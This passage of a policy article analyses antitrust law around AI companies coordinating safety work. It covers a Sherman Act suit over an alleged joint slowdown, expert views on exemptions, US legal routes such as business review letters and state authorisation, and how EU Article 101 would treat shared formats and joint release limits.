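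The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. They claim that subscribers will get less improvement for the same price, not that prices rose. If the service were worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers than it would otherwise have been, their losses after a year would be $120 million, or $360 million once trebled. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that any slowdown had not yet affected the products people were using.

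The lawsuit doesn't allege that the companies' safety fears are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Under *Professional Engineers*, the plaintiffs don't need to allege this. Stan adds that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's call for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. Citing his statement this way could make other executives more reluctant to ask the government for permission in public, even if the court rejects the argument.

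ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Altman telling Amodei that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work". That position is easy to defend for shared tests and jailbreak warnings, which the lawsuit does not target, but much harder for a joint slowdown. The first case conference is due on 23 December.

### The case against an exemption

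In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection if they agreed to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

Some of the anonymous experts thought the rule of reason could already distinguish honest cooperation from collusion. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that a law written for today's technology would soon be out of date, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. A third wanted the government to regulate the most advanced models directly, because the companies had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

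One expert objected even to letting agencies weigh safety against competition. In the expert's view, this might conflict with *Professional Engineers* and could lead companies to justify other agreements by citing whatever social goal was popular at the time. If that view is right, the agencies could issue guidance on sharing indicators and writing formats, but only legislators could make a joint delay legal by deciding that it was worth the harm.

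The panel answered a question about coordinating releases, so its opposition is weak evidence about a narrower exemption for exchanging jailbreaks. The Trump administration has dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", but it also promised in April to help them coordinate against distillation. Congress could separate the two parts of the Schiff–Banks bill and pass the protection for information sharing first.

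### Routes that already exist

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law already allows AI companies to do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The table compares four routes that could help American developers.

| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of a particular plan | It doesn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing |
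| Joint research law | The rule of reason, and no triple damages after notice to the government | It excludes agreements to restrict output |
| 2004 standards law | Similar protection for organisations that write standards | It doesn't protect the companies that take part |
| State authorisation | Immunity from federal antitrust law | State officials must actively supervise the companies |

Business review letters often take months, which is too slow for a warning about a new jailbreak. But companies could submit one request describing a permanent exchange, including what members may send and who can see it. If the department approved the exchange, members wouldn't need a new letter for each warning. In 2000, the department used this procedure to clear an electricity research group's plan for sharing information about cyberattacks.

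The joint research law could cover companies that build a classifier or design an evaluation together. Just Security considers the law a poor fit for fast-moving work because it generally requires a formal arrangement, though companies could set one up in advance. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the law to allow temporary pauses after developers discover a specific danger.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 protects organisations whose procedures are open, balanced and fair and include a right of appeal. A standards body that let three founders control its decisions might not qualify. Even if it did, a plaintiff could still seek triple damages from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic over their employees' actions on its committees.

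*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Just Security, September 2026) describes the fourth route. Under a doctrine dating from 1943, federal antitrust law does not apply to certain conduct that a state authorises. For private companies to be exempt, the state must clearly express a policy of replacing competition in some area, and its officials must actively supervise the companies' conduct. California could, for example, let developers agree to delay releasing a model that failed a biological weapons test, and have state scientists review each delay.

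The state would need to supervise the scheme as well as approve it. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told people who weren't dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. In 2015, the Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity because dentists controlled it and the state had not supervised its decision. A state AI board made up mostly of developers' employees could be denied immunity for the same reasons. An effective board would need independent officials who understood the tests and could overrule the companies, and governments are already struggling to hire such people.

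### EU competition law

None of these routes protects a company in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose purpose or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rules up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

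Shared formats fit these rules fairly easily. Under the Commission's guidelines, a standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, companies are free not to follow it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. The EU's code on marking AI-generated content similarly requires groups with a shared detector to admit other signatories.

Joint limits on products are harder to justify, but the Commission has not always forbidden them. In 1999, it allowed manufacturers to agree to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient washing machines, estimating that the environmental benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. But in 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a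 fine by reporting the agreement.

An agreement not to release any model that failed a biological weapons test would be closer to the washing-machine case, in which manufacturers removed their worst products. An agreement to slow down every new model would be closer to the diesel case, in which car makers held back better products. The Commission's newer guidelines are also stricter about counting benefits to society, and generally require the people who benefit to overlap substantially with the people who buy the product. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell their models in both the United States and Europe, so even if Congress legalised a joint delay, the companies would still need to satisfy Article 101 before applying it in Europe.
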